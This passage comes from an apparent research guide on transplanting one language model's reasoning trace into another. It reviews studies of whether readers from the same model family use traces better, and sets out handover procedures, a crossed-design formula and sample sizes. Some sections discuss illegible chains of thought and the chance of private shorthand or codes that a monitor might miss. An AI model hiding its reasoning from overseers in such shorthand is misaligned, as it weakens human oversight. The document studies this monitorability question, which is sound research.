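The problems came from three benchmarks. AIME is a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions that draw on specialist knowledge, with up to ten options. ZebraLogic has puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house and what they own. An answer to one of these puzzles counts only if every entry is right.

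The researchers also measured each model's accuracy with its own trace, which gives the following baseline, in percent:

| Model | Role | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Writer | 84 | 81 | 96 |
| Qwen3-4B | Writer | 70 | 76 | 90 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Writer | 77 | 83 | 80 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reader | 46 | 63 | 62 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reader | 16 | 41 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reader | 37 | 62 | 25 |
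| SmolLM3-3B | Reader | 40 | 63 | 10 |

With the complete trace, the readers were nearly as accurate as the writers. The average gap was 0.17 points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic, where part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format. Judged by the final scores alone, the traces look like excellent explanations.

Using partial traces on AIME, Cheng and colleagues compared the piece in which the correct answer first appeared with the piece at which the reader was first correct. They included only cases where the writer was right and the reader eventually answered correctly. In force-answer mode, where the reader had to answer immediately, 94.5% of first correct answers came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. In most of these cases, then, the reader was correct only once it could copy the answer.

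That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers counted the answer as present as soon as the correct integer appeared as a separate number anywhere in the trace. A small integer could appear by coincidence in an earlier calculation, and they would then have dated the leak too early.

On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of first correct answers in force-answer mode came before the trace stated the answer. This doesn't mean the early reasoning was especially clear, because the readers already differed in accuracy before they saw any of the trace. Their accuracy ranking mostly stayed the same as they saw more, which suggests they were drawing on their own knowledge. A reader also gets another chance to guess at each stage, so some of its first correct answers will be lucky guesses.

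ZebraLogic falls in between. In force-answer mode, 40.1% of first correct answers came before the full solution appeared in one place. But when readers first answered correctly, an average of 82.8% of the individual entries had already appeared in the trace. A filter that removed only complete solutions would have left most of the answer in the text, so the tester needs to track each component of structured answers like these separately.

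For MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic, the researchers used a DeepSeek model to find the leaks, because the answers can appear in many forms. They checked 50 of its full-answer labels on each benchmark by hand and agreed with all of them.

Readers that could continue reasoning did much better with partial traces. On AIME, 88.11% of their first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer. On ZebraLogic the share was 77.1%, and at that point the readers had seen only 37.7% of the entries on average.

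Some of these readers could presumably have solved the problem without help, since their own accuracy on AIME ranged from 16% to 46%. Cheng and colleagues therefore examined the 494 AIME cases where the reader failed without the trace but succeeded with part of it, before the answer appeared. They had a model classify what the text contributed. In 235 cases the text mainly offered an approach, such as a way to set up the equations, and in 234 it contained steps of the derivation. The other 25 were mixed or unclear. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked, so the even split is only approximate.

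These cases are the study's best evidence that reasoning can pass from one model to another, because the trace did not state the answer and the reader had not solved the problem without it. Chance still plays some part, since a reader that can solve a problem about half the time may fail when given no trace and succeed on its next attempt, whatever the added text contains. Running the no-trace condition as many times as the partial-trace condition would show how often that happens.

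Readers can also easily agree too early. In the same study, the researchers stopped the trace as soon as all four readers gave the same answer. On AIME, only 66.89% of these agreements came after the answer had appeared, and accuracy in force-answer mode was 11.93 points below the writers' own. When the readers had to agree on the same answer at two stages in a row, 91.67% of agreements came after the answer had appeared, and accuracy was 1.51 points above the writers'. When all four readers gave the same wrong integer, the shared text had probably led them to an intermediate result.

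### What the ten-piece study can show about family

The three writers and four readers form twelve pairs. Four are Qwen with Qwen, and the other eight combine different families, though models from different families may still share training traces. Cheng and colleagues did not analyse the results by family.

In one of their charts, Qwen3-4B wrote the reasoning and the readers had to answer AIME problems immediately. The accuracy curves of all four readers nearly coincided, so the two Qwen readers had no visible advantage over the Llama-based reader or SmolLM3. This doesn't rule out a family effect, because readers in this condition mostly copied a stated number, which any model can do. An effect from shared notation or habits would be more likely to appear in free-generation mode, before the trace gives the answer.

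The appendix plots a separate curve for each pair but doesn't list the values, so a small difference would be hard to see. The researchers have released their code and outputs, so anyone could calculate agreement for each pair and correct it for the no-trace baseline.

MMLU-Pro would be a good benchmark to start with because Qwen3-1.7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and SmolLM3-3B all score between 62% and 63% on it with their own traces. Differences in overall ability should therefore matter less. If Qwen3-1.7B gained more than the other two from Qwen traces but not from gpt-oss traces, that would suggest a family effect. ZebraLogic would be a poor choice because Qwen3-1.7B solves 62% of the puzzles on its own, while the other two solve 25% and 10%.

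## Handing over the text without favouring a related reader

Once the tester has a baseline, they give the readers the trace. Careless formatting here can produce what looks like a family effect. Models from one developer usually share conventions for dividing text into units, marking whose turn it is, separating reasoning from the answer and presenting the result. If a trace keeps the writer's conventions, a related model will be able to use it more easily, however good the reasoning is.

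### How formatting favours relatives

A model's tokenizer splits text into units and turns each one into a number from that model's vocabulary. One tokenizer may treat "anything" as a single unit while another splits it into "any" and "thing". If a tester passes on the writer's numbers instead of its text, a reader with the same tokenizer gets the bakery trace and any other reader gets gibberish. A fixed length limit is a less obvious problem, because the same trace can take up more units in one vocabulary than in another, and the limit might cut off the ending only for an unrelated reader.

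Developers also wrap each conversation in a chat template, a fixed layout with control markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Reasoning models have extra markers for the start and end of the reasoning. If the bakery trace still ends with the writer's closing marker, a related reader will probably stop reasoning there and answer. An unrelated reader may treat the marker as stray text and keep reasoning, so the two readers are no longer doing the same task.

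Answer formats can distort the results even more. Roytburg and colleagues placed each partial trace at the start of the reader's own reply and let the reader continue for up to 1,024 tokens. If their software found no answer in the expected format, they added the words "The answer is" and the start of an answer box, then let the reader finish. They did this for 98.5% of Llama-3.2-1B's attempts on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but for only 19.5% of Phi-3-Mini's. On mathematics problems, they did it for 0.9% of Llama's attempts and 14.0% of Phi's.

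Without that second prompt, Llama could have scored at most 1.5% on GPQA, even if it had understood every trace. Even with it, Phi gave no usable answer in 14.8% of its attempts at LSAT logic questions, compared with 1.9% for Llama. Leaving those attempts out hardly changed how Roytburg and colleagues ranked the writers by Phi's results. But missing answers are more likely to distort a comparison of readers, because the share of them differs so much between readers. The tester should report that share for every reader.

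Cheng and colleagues avoided several of these problems. They kept only the text between the writer's reasoning markers and put it into each reader's own chat template. For each benchmark, they prompted every reader to answer with the same cue, such as "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is:" for AIME.

### The handover step by step

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Allspark*, describe the handover in more detail, because their method has models from different families continue each other's reasoning. They train a small model to contribute passages to a shared trace, then pair it with a larger model that they leave unchanged. The two take turns, and the larger one always starts the trace and gives the final answer. Each change of turn works as follows:

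1. Give both models the same task, laid out in each model's own chat format.
2. Convert the writer's passage back into ordinary text with the writer's tokenizer.
3. Remove the writer's control markers and add the passage to the shared trace.
4. Convert the whole trace into the reader's units with the reader's tokenizer.
5. Measure its length in those units, leaving room for the answer.
6. Place the trace in the reader's own reasoning channel, the part of its template where its own reasoning normally goes.
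7. When the reasoning is over, close the channel with the reader's own marker, ask for the answer separately and grade only that answer.

A transplant test can use the same procedure with a complete trace and a single handover. The tester should leave any other changes to the separate rewriting step, because expanding an abbreviation or translating a foreign word at this stage would remove some of what the later comparison is meant to detect.

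Some readers have no reasoning channel, including the two small models that Roytburg and colleagues used. Many commercial models have one, but outsiders can't write in it. In both cases, the tester has to put the trace somewhere else, such as in the user's message, labelled as another model's reasoning. All readers should then get it that way. If related readers get the trace in their reasoning channel and unrelated readers get it in a message, the tester can't tell whether a difference comes from relatedness or from placement.

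The tester can check the procedure by sending a reader's own trace through it. Converting the text into units, back into text and into units again should barely change the reader's accuracy. If accuracy drops, the handover is causing the loss, and the tester should fix it before comparing readers.

### What Allspark found across families

Liang and colleagues trained Inkling-Small, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, on 904 tasks from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles whose answers are grids. During training, its partner was a frozen copy of itself. They then paired it on 96 held-out tasks with two much larger models from other developers, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Each condition had three attempts per task, or 288 attempts.

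Kimi's accuracy was 11.5 percentage points higher with Inkling-Small's contributions than without them. Nemotron's rose by 17.7 points in its medium thinking mode and 5.2 in its full mode. Inkling-Small was trained only with a copy of itself, but larger models with different tokenizers could apparently use what it wrote.

But the larger models had another advantage when they worked with a partner. Liang and colleagues closed the reasoning and asked for an answer, even if the pair had run out of reasoning space. A larger model working alone had the same total allowance but had to stop reasoning and answer without being prompted. If it reasoned until the space ran out, it gave no answer and failed the task. Some of the gain may therefore come from the prompt to answer. A tester can avoid this by closing the reasoning and asking for an answer in the no-trace baseline too.

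The cross-family runs also had no untrained partner for comparison. Liang and colleagues did include one when both models came from the same family. These are the accuracy figures, in percent:

| Model giving the answer | Task | Alone | With untrained partner | With trained partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | ARC-AGI-2 | 60.4 | 60.4 | 70.8 |
| Inkling | ARC-AGI-2 | 75.0 | 66.7 | 76.0 |
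| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 96.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Logical reasoning | 81.2 | 79.7 | 82.8 |

In the first row, the untrained partner is a copy of Inkling-Small, so the test is close to the check in which a reader gets its own text back. Accuracy did not change, which suggests the handovers did no harm. In the other rows, text from a smaller, untrained relative lowered accuracy, so a shared family doesn't make a weak writer useful. Each figure comes from one attempt at 96 or 128 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

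In one coding example, Qwen3-4B on its own wrote a correct program for spelling out numbers up to 99. Its smaller Qwen partner then contributed a list of tens with an entry missing. After reading it, Qwen3-4B wrote a program that printed "eighty-nine" for 99. Qwen3-4B very probably took the error from its partner's text, since it had been right alone. However, Liang and colleagues selected their examples and caution that these don't establish the effect of any single passage.

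Allspark has the reader write part of the trace and measures accuracy rather than agreement with the writer, so it is not strictly a transplant test. Its cross-family and same-family gains can't be compared directly, because the larger models differ in ability and ran with different settings. The results do show that this handover can pass useful text between families.

### Whether readers notice foreign text

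Putting a trace in a reader's reasoning channel presents another model's words as the reader's own. If the reader recognises that it didn't write them, it might ignore them or check them more carefully. Unrelated readers might then do worse only because the writer's style is less familiar to them.

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice changes to their own reasoning. They gave questions from GPQA, MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025 to four large open models from different developers (gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking). They altered half of the traces, so a model that guessed would be right 50% of the time. They told the models in the prompt that someone might have changed their reasoning.

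In one condition, each model received a complete trace and said whether it had been modified. The changes included swapping in another model's trace for the same problem, deleting the second half and inserting one irrelevant step. Accuracy was usually only a little above 50%, and often not significantly so, even when the whole trace came from another model. The models tended to detect changes better on AIME than on the other two sets.

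In a second condition, the models received the first half of a trace and had to comment on any change while they continued it. Accuracy was often below 50% for swapped and paraphrased text. In early trials without the warning, the models performed at chance throughout, so the researchers dropped that version.

Napa and colleagues also compared how well models detected changes to their own traces and to other models' traces. They found no significant difference for any of the four models. Earlier studies found that models tend to prefer their own final answers and can recognise them to some extent, but this ability may not extend to reasoning.

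When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant sentence, the models located it between 42.5% (gpt-oss) and 89.5% (Qwen) of the time on MMLU-Pro. Their accuracy at locating a deleted or paraphrased step was only in the low single digits. A leftover control marker is probably more like an irrelevant sentence than a paraphrase, which is another reason to remove markers carefully.

These results make it less likely that an unrelated reader rejects a trace because it looks foreign. They do not rule it out, since a model could give foreign text less weight without reporting anything unusual. The four models also came from four developers, so the study never tested a trace swapped in from a close relative. A tester could run each reader twice, once with the trace in its reasoning channel and once with it openly labelled as another model's. If only the unrelated readers' results change, placement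 is affecting the comparison.

### Shorthand and garbled traces

Even a perfect handover keeps the writer's wording. Reinforcement learning often rewards a model for correct answers, however readable its reasoning is. The resulting traces can drop grammar, mix languages or use familiar words in unfamiliar ways. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI drew attention to such vocabulary in 2025. A well-known fragment from OpenAI's o3 reads "disclaim disclaim illusions".

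A related model might find such shorthand easier to follow, as with "sw" in the bakery example. Mixed languages could have the same effect without any private meaning, since a reader trained on a lot of Chinese will follow a Chinese aside more easily than one trained mainly on English. Both effects can occur without a deliberate code, which calls for a separate check.

It is hard to say how common such text is. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post about chains of thought, one participant accepts that the strangeness is real but notes that the published examples are cherry-picked. But when Emmons and colleagues had a model rate traces from several 2025 frontier models on difficult questions from ordinary benchmarks, it rated both legibility and coverage high.

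The most specific figures come from Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, and they have not held up well. Jose asked DeepSeek-R1 100 GPQA questions without the answer options, three times each, and had GPT-4o score how illegible the traces were. The average was 4.30, where higher means less legible. A blogger known as nostalgebraist repeated the experiment in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* and found that a company called Targon had hosted the model in the original run. With another host, Novita, the results were very different:

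| R1 hosted by | Average illegibility | Traces scoring 7 or more | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. Since R1 was clearer and more accurate on Novita, the most likely explanation is a problem with the Targon setup. In the comments, Jose called the new evidence convincing and accepted that the paper doesn't support some of its conclusions. Jose added that the grader may also have given bad scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. Another post, *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, also describes difficulty reproducing the behaviour in open models and problems with using models as judges. For example, a judge might penalise Chinese words that make sense in context.

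The records of a transplant test should therefore include the host as well as the model's name. A badly configured host can make a writer's text look like shorthand or make a reader seem unable to follow a clear trace. In hindsight, Jose suggested comparing the model's performance across hosts before using one.

It is also unclear whether strange text helps the model that writes it. In the Targon data, 42 of the 60 least legible answers were wrong. On questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's on the same questions. The garbled text was therefore probably worse than ordinary reasoning would have been, but as Jose points out, it could still have been better than no text. Testing that would require stopping the model where its trace becomes illegible and asking for an answer, which nostalgebraist did not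 do.

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from late 2025, deliberately produced strange text by training small models distilled from R1 on mathematics with several reinforcement-learning setups. Some setups led to high accuracy alongside nonsensical tokens, especially at high temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. The nonsense evidently didn't stop the models from solving problems, but it could still have been useless filler.

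Traces can also be hard to use because they leave too much out. Roytburg and colleagues collected about 84,000 traces from twelve writers and measured how well partial traces helped Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B reach the right answer. The most accurate writer, gpt-oss-120b, ranked eleventh for how much its traces helped, and longer traces generally helped more. The researchers link its low rank to its condensed reasoning. Small readers may struggle with missing steps whoever wrote the trace, so this result doesn't show that a related reader would do better.

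None of these findings shows whether related models read shorthand better than unrelated ones do. Work on illegible text mostly measures how legible a judge finds it and how often the writer is right. Testing the family explanation would require giving two readers of similar ability, one related to the writer and one not, the same set of that writer's traces, some strange and some plainly worded. If the related reader's advantage were larger on the strange traces, shared shorthand would be a plausible cause.

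## Comparing related and unrelated readers

Suppose a tester gives one Qwen model's traces to two readers, another Qwen model and a Gemma model, and the Qwen reader reaches the writer's answer more often. This could be because the Qwen reader and the writer share a family, or the Qwen reader might be better at mathematics and do better with any model's traces. To tell these explanations apart, the tester also needs to see how both readers do with traces from a Gemma writer.

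### The crossed design

Take two families, A and B, and choose a writer and a reader from each. Both readers read both writers' traces on the same questions, which gives four scores. If A→B stands for the score of B's reader on A's traces, then

family effect = ½ [(A→A) + (B→B) − (A→B) − (B→A)]

To see why this works, suppose that each score is a sum of separate parts. There is an overall average m, an amount w for how much the writer's traces help any reader, an amount r for the reader's ability, and a bonus f if writer and reader are related:

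- A→A = m + w_A + r_A + f
- B→B = m + w_B + r_B + f
- A→B = m + w_A + r_B
- B→A = m + w_B + r_A

Adding the first two scores and subtracting the other two cancels m and the terms for both writers and both readers. This leaves 2f, so half the result is the family effect. If the bonus differs between the families, the formula gives the average of the two bonuses.

Testing both readers on only one model's traces can be misleading, as some invented scores show. A's reader scores 60% on A's traces and 50% on B's. B's reader scores 66% on A's traces and 64% on B's. A tester who used only A's traces would see the unrelated reader score 6 points higher and conclude that family doesn't matter. But B's reader scores 14 points higher on B's traces. B's reader is 10 points better on average, and each reader gains 4 points when it is related to the model that wrote the traces.

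If the scores measure accuracy, the no-trace baseline also cancels, because a reader's accuracy without the trace doesn't depend on which model wrote it. If the scores measure agreement with the writer, related models often agree more even when the reader hasn't seen the trace, so the baseline doesn't cancel and the tester has to subtract each pair's own no-trace agreement before using the formula.

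### When the effects do not add up

The cancellation works only if the effects of writer quality and reader ability add together, which they may not. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a trace's usefulness can depend on the reader's competence and the structure of the task.

The sum fails most simply when scores hit a ceiling. Suppose there is no family effect, a weak writer and a weak reader together score 50%, a strong writer adds 30 points and a strong reader adds another 30. The strong writer and strong reader should together score 110%, but the maximum is 100%. If both belong to family A, the formula gives (100 + 50 − 80 − 80)/2 = −5 points. If the strong writer belongs to A and the strong reader to B, it gives (80 + 80 − 100 − 50)/2 = +5 points. A ceiling can therefore hide a real family effect or make one appear when none exists.

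The size of a gain in percentage points can also depend on the starting score. Multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 1.5 raises a reader's score from 50% to 60%, but from 90% to only 93%. A tester can check whether the result changes when the calculation uses the logarithm of the odds instead. The choice of scale matters less if the tester chooses questions on which all four scores are far from both 0% and 100%.

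If A's reader does better with A's traces and B's reader does better with B's, stretching or squeezing the scale cannot reverse either advantage. But when both readers do better with the same writer's traces and differ only in how much better, a different scale could make the apparent family effect disappear.

With more families, the tester can check the assumption directly. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) does this for conversations that one model starts and another finishes. It predicts each pair's change in performance from an average, an effect for the first model and an effect for the second, all fitted to every pair of different models, and compares the prediction with the observed change. In a transplant test, the tester could fit the same kinds of terms to the unrelated pairs only and use them to predict the related pairs' scores.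 The family effect would be the amount by which the related pairs' scores exceed those predictions.

### Gemma and Llama on 5,000 problems

*Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports all the scores needed for the four-way comparison. The writers were Google's Gemma-3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and the readers were the smaller Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each writer worked through the 5,000 competition problems in the MATH test set. The researchers then cut the reasoning traces short and had each reader finish them.

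The researchers chose where to cut each trace by how surprising the text was to the model that wrote it. A model gives every token a probability as it writes, and less probable tokens count as more surprising. The cuts fell where 25%, 50% and 75% of the trace's total surprise had built up, so the 25% cut is not necessarily a quarter of the way through the text. Both readers got the partial trace in the user's message after the question, with the same instructions, so neither had an advantage from placement.

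The first four columns of scores give accuracy in percent. The last column is the result of applying the formula to Lu and colleagues' scores, a calculation they do not make themselves.

| Cut | Gemma to Gemma | Llama to Llama | Gemma to Llama | Llama to Gemma | Family effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 41.76 | 42.18 | 43.60 | 36.16 | +2.1 |
| 50% | 49.86 | 46.26 | 53.24 | 38.50 | +2.2 |
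| 75% | 55.26 | 50.06 | 63.80 | 41.98 | −0.2 |

At the first cut, the calculation is (41.76 + 42.18 − 43.60 − 36.16)/2 = 2.09. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 points if the four scores are independent. They are not quite, because all four pairs worked on the same problems, and a problem-by-problem analysis would probably give a smaller error. The estimates at 25% and 50% are about three standard errors above zero, and the one at 75% is indistinguishable from zero.

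The larger differences in the table have little to do with family. The Llama reader did better than the Gemma reader on both writers' traces at every cut, and both readers did better on Gemma's traces than on Llama's. The Llama reader did better on the unrelated writer's traces at every cut, by 13.7 points at the last one.

A small advantage that disappears late in the trace would make sense, because at the first cut the reader must pick up the writer's approach and do most of the work, while at the last cut it may only have to finish a calculation or copy a result. Lu and colleagues describe no filter for stated answers, and copying would help both readers.

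The estimates at the first two cuts stay positive when the scale changes, but the result at the last cut is less clear. With log-odds, the three estimates are 0.09, 0.09 and −0.01, the same pattern as before. When each reader's gain is divided by its remaining room to improve, they are 0.03, 0.02 and −0.03, and the last figure would mean that unrelated readers had a slight advantage. If each reader had gained more from its related writer's traces, no change of scale could remove the effect, but both readers gained more from Gemma's. The two early estimates could therefore partly reflect how writer quality and reader ability combine.

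Lu and colleagues also scored the reasoning itself, using a Qwen model trained to judge each step of a mathematical solution. This model comes from a different developer than either family. Applying the formula to the average step scores, which run from 0 to 1, gives 0.017, 0.007 and 0.003 at the three cuts. Some of this decline occurs because the scores cover the whole combined trace, and a later cut leaves fewer steps written by the reader.

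The prompt specified clear reasoning in numbered steps for every model, which left less room for each family's own notation and may have made the families look more alike than they normally are. Reasoning models that write freely might show a larger effect.

### Where the 40% decline came from

Lu and colleagues report a consistent disparity between same-family and cross-family pairs and conclude that family alignment plays a "decisive role". In their main example, the Gemma reader continues Llama's traces. At the first cut, Gemma scored 36.16%, about 40% lower in relative terms than the 60.80% the Llama writer scored on its own.

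Nearly all of that 40% decline comes from handing the problem to a much weaker model. The Llama writer has 70 billion weights, and the Gemma reader has one billion. The reader scored 36.28% with no trace, so the opening of Llama's trace barely changed its accuracy. The same calculation for the related Gemma pair gives a decline of 38.6%, from the writer's 68.06% to 41.76%.

A comparison with the reader's own score gives a more useful picture. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, from the reader's score without a trace:

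| Cut | Gemma to Gemma | Llama to Llama | Gemma to Llama | Llama to Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +5.5 | −5.6 | −4.2 | −0.1 |
| 50% | +13.6 | −1.5 | +5.5 | +2.2 |
| 75% | +19.0 | +2.3 | +16.0 | +5.7 |

The largest loss is in a same-family pair. The Llama reader did worse with a quarter of the other model's trace than with no trace, and still slightly worse with half.

Lu and colleagues considered their two readers matched on ability, citing published MATH scores of 48.0% for the Gemma reader and 47.2% for the Llama reader. But in their own runs, Gemma scored 36.28% and Llama scored 47.76%. This 11-point gap is larger than any family effect in their data, so a tester should match readers on scores measured with the same prompts and grading as the main test.

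Their argument also relies partly on a second measure, normalized relative gain, which is meant to measure how much a handover improves on a model's original accuracy. For the Gemma pair at the first cut, the printed value is 0.37, but the printed accuracies give −0.39 relative to the writer and +0.15 relative to the reader. On Gemma's traces, the measure is higher for the Gemma reader than for the Llama reader, although the Llama reader was more accurate, so it is poor evidence of a family effect.

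### A larger grid

*CoT-X* (2025) gives stronger support for a family effect. It tests compressed traces across a grid of writers and readers and finds that transfer is consistently stronger within families than between them. If every family has the same number of writers and readers and the grid includes every pair, comparing the average score of related pairs with that of unrelated pairs removes the effect of ability, as the four-score formula does.

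The study's other main finding is that DeepSeek-R1 traces work better for Qwen3 readers than Qwen3 traces do for DeepSeek-R1 readers. This is weaker evidence about family, because the difference could come from R1 models writing better or Qwen3 models reading better, and the formula averages over both directions. If the grid includes DeepSeek's smaller R1 models, which started from Qwen or Llama weights, the study may count some related pairs as unrelated, making the family effect look smaller than it is.

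The study also finds that larger readers are better at using compressed traces. If that advantage is greater with some writers than with others, the effects of reader ability and writer quality aren't additive, and a tester would want to compare families separately at each reader size.

### Information about the writer

A model's trace can be more useful for predicting that model's answers than for predicting another model's, even if the trace uses no notation. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* with three models of seven or eight billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

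The experiment used 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, received the passage, the first question and the target model's answer to it. It then predicted the target's answer to the second question, once with the target's explanation and once without. The score is the increase in the share of exactly correct predictions when the explanation was included.

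Chains of thought helped the most, raising exact matches by 24.0 points for Llama, 22.3 for Qwen and 18.4 for Mistral. Explanations written after the answer added only 2.8 to 4.5 points. Some of the gain from chains of thought may be leakage, since in one printed example the second question is about an office discussed in the reasoning.

Hong and Roth then used one model's reasoning to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised exact matches by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. They conclude that most of the useful information concerns the task and a smaller part is specific to the model.

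The 5.8-point gap overstates the model-specific part, because Qwen and Mistral also gained less from their own reasoning. Their own traces improved predictions of their answers by an average of 20.3 points, so replacing those traces with Llama's reduced the gain by about 2.1 points.

Neither gap measures a family effect, because GPT-5-mini was the only reader and there was no more or less closely related reader to compare it with. The model-specific part is information about what the writer will answer. In the bakery example, the trace with the arithmetic slip helps any reader predict that its writer will say "three", but it is less useful for predicting the answer of a model that wouldn't make the slip. A reader can use this information without any special notation.

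This kind of information also raises the score in a transplant test that measures agreement with the writer. The crossed design accounts for this if both readers can use the information equally well, because its contribution is then part of the writer's effect and cancels.

### Weaker readers

In their twelve-writer study, Roytburg and colleagues gave the small readers Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B each correct trace three sentences at a time and had them try to finish the problem at each stage. The researchers calculated two measures from the results.

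First-order transfer utility is the reader's average accuracy over all stages. A writer scores well if its traces help from early on. Second-order transfer utility measures how evenly the help is spread. The researchers divide the trace into 50 stages, find the share h(x) of traces on which the reader is first correct at stage x, and calculate

−Σ h(x) log h(x) / log 50

The result is 1 if first correct answers are spread evenly across the stages and 0 if they all come at the same stage. A trace that gives everything away in its first line would do well on the first measure, and the second is meant to catch that. The table shows the overall rankings, where 1 is best:

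| Writer | Own accuracy | First-order rank | Second-order rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76% | 9 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68% | 10 | 6 |
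| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 11 | 5 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 3 |

More accurate writers tended to be slightly less helpful, with a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order utility. Kimi ranked first partly because some of its partial traces already stated the answer. When the researchers excluded such traces, Kimi fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on the science questions in GPQA.

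Models from the same developer often rank close together. Three Qwen models rank fourth to sixth, and the two Gemma models rank seventh and eighth. Neither reader shares a developer with any of the writers, so this pattern suggests that models from one family write traces that are similarly useful to unrelated readers. That similarity belongs to the writer's part of the score, not to the formula's family effect.

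The two readers also ranked the writers similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.90 on the first measure. A writer's usefulness to one small, unrelated reader therefore predicts well its usefulness to another. This doesn't rule out a family effect, since neither reader is related to the writers.

Finishing a trace is also easier to measure than checking one, so Roytburg and colleagues tested whether the two are correlated by having small models judge whether complete traces were correct. On MATH, with errors planted in some traces, Phi-3.5-mini's F1 score, which combines the share of errors it caught with the share of its error reports that were right, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the writer's first-order utility. On GPQA the correlation was 0.06. The researchers suggest that checking graduate-level science takes facts that a small model doesn't have, however clear the trace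 is.

### A Qwen reader for Qwen traces

In their appendix, Roytburg and colleagues add a reader, Qwen2.5-14B, from one of the writers' families. They compare how much each writer's first-order score rises when it replaces Phi-3-Mini as the reader. They count four writers as Qwen-based: the two Qwen3 models, QwQ-32B and the DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen weights.

On 151 MATH problems, the Qwen-based writers gained 33.2 points and the other eight gained 24.2, a difference of 9.0 points. On GPQA the gains were 17.0 and 13.3 points, a difference of 3.7. Both differences were statistically significant. The Qwen-based writers rose in the ranking by an average of two places on MATH and one on GPQA, but only half a place on the LSAT logic questions.

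This is also a crossed comparison, because each writer is its own control and the same two readers read both groups of writers. Only one of the four combinations pairs related models, so the tester should use the whole difference, not half of it, to estimate the family effect. On that basis, the MATH estimate is about four times as large as the early estimates for Gemma and Llama.

The true figure may be smaller. Qwen2.5-14B is a much stronger reader than Phi-3-Mini, so writers whose traces already worked well for Phi had less room to gain. This probably isn't a large problem on MATH, where both groups of writers averaged about 45% with the study's two usual readers on the full set. On GPQA, the other writers averaged 56% and the Qwen-based ones 53%, so a ceiling effect could account for part of the 3.7 points.

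The study's Llama-3.3-70B, a strong reader from outside the family, would be a better comparison than Phi. On MATH, Llama's ranking of the writers had a correlation of 0.92 with Phi's, while Qwen2.5-14B's had a correlation of 0.83 with Phi's. That fits a family effect, but on GPQA both correlations were 0.81, which gives no sign of one. Repeating the comparison of gains with Llama in place of Phi would be a more direct test.

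The models' lineages also weaken the comparison. The group of other writers includes NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-32B. A tester should trace its starting weights before calling it unrelated, because the NVIDIA model that Pal and colleagues used turned out to descend from Qwen. The four Qwen-based writers are related to one another, so they provide less evidence than four unrelated writers would.

The strongest readers score high whoever wrote the trace, which leaves little room for differences between writers to show. When Qwen3-4B read the MATH traces in its own reasoning channel, its first-order scores ranged from 83% to 98% across all twelve writers, while Phi's ranged from 49% to 75%. Weaker readers are therefore useful even to a tester who doesn't care about oversight, as long as those readers have enough subject knowledge to use the trace.

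### How many questions and families

For two families with scores near 50%, the standard error of the family effect is about 50/√n percentage points, where n is the number of questions. With 100 questions, that is 5 points, too much to see an effect of the size found for Gemma and Llama. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about:

| True family effect | Questions |
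|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 |
| 5 points | 800 |
| 2 points | 4,900 |

These figures assume that the four scores are independent. Using the same questions for all four scores usually reduces the number needed, perhaps by half. Subtracting a separate no-trace baseline from every pair adds noise and can double the number needed. In either case, the tester should analyse the results question by question, so that the calculation reflects how the scores vary together.

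More questions can't make up for having only two families. Some pairs of models will suit each other for reasons unrelated to family, and with four scores the formula can't distinguish this from a real effect of family. Biologists have the same problem when they test whether a disease is better at infecting the plants it evolved alongside. *Co-evolution in a landrace meta-population* reports a crossed experiment with barley populations and their pathogens. Its statistical model has terms for each plant population, each pathogen population and whether the two come from the same place. The researchers test the last term against the variation between pairs of populations, not between individual plants, because the population is the proper unit of replication.

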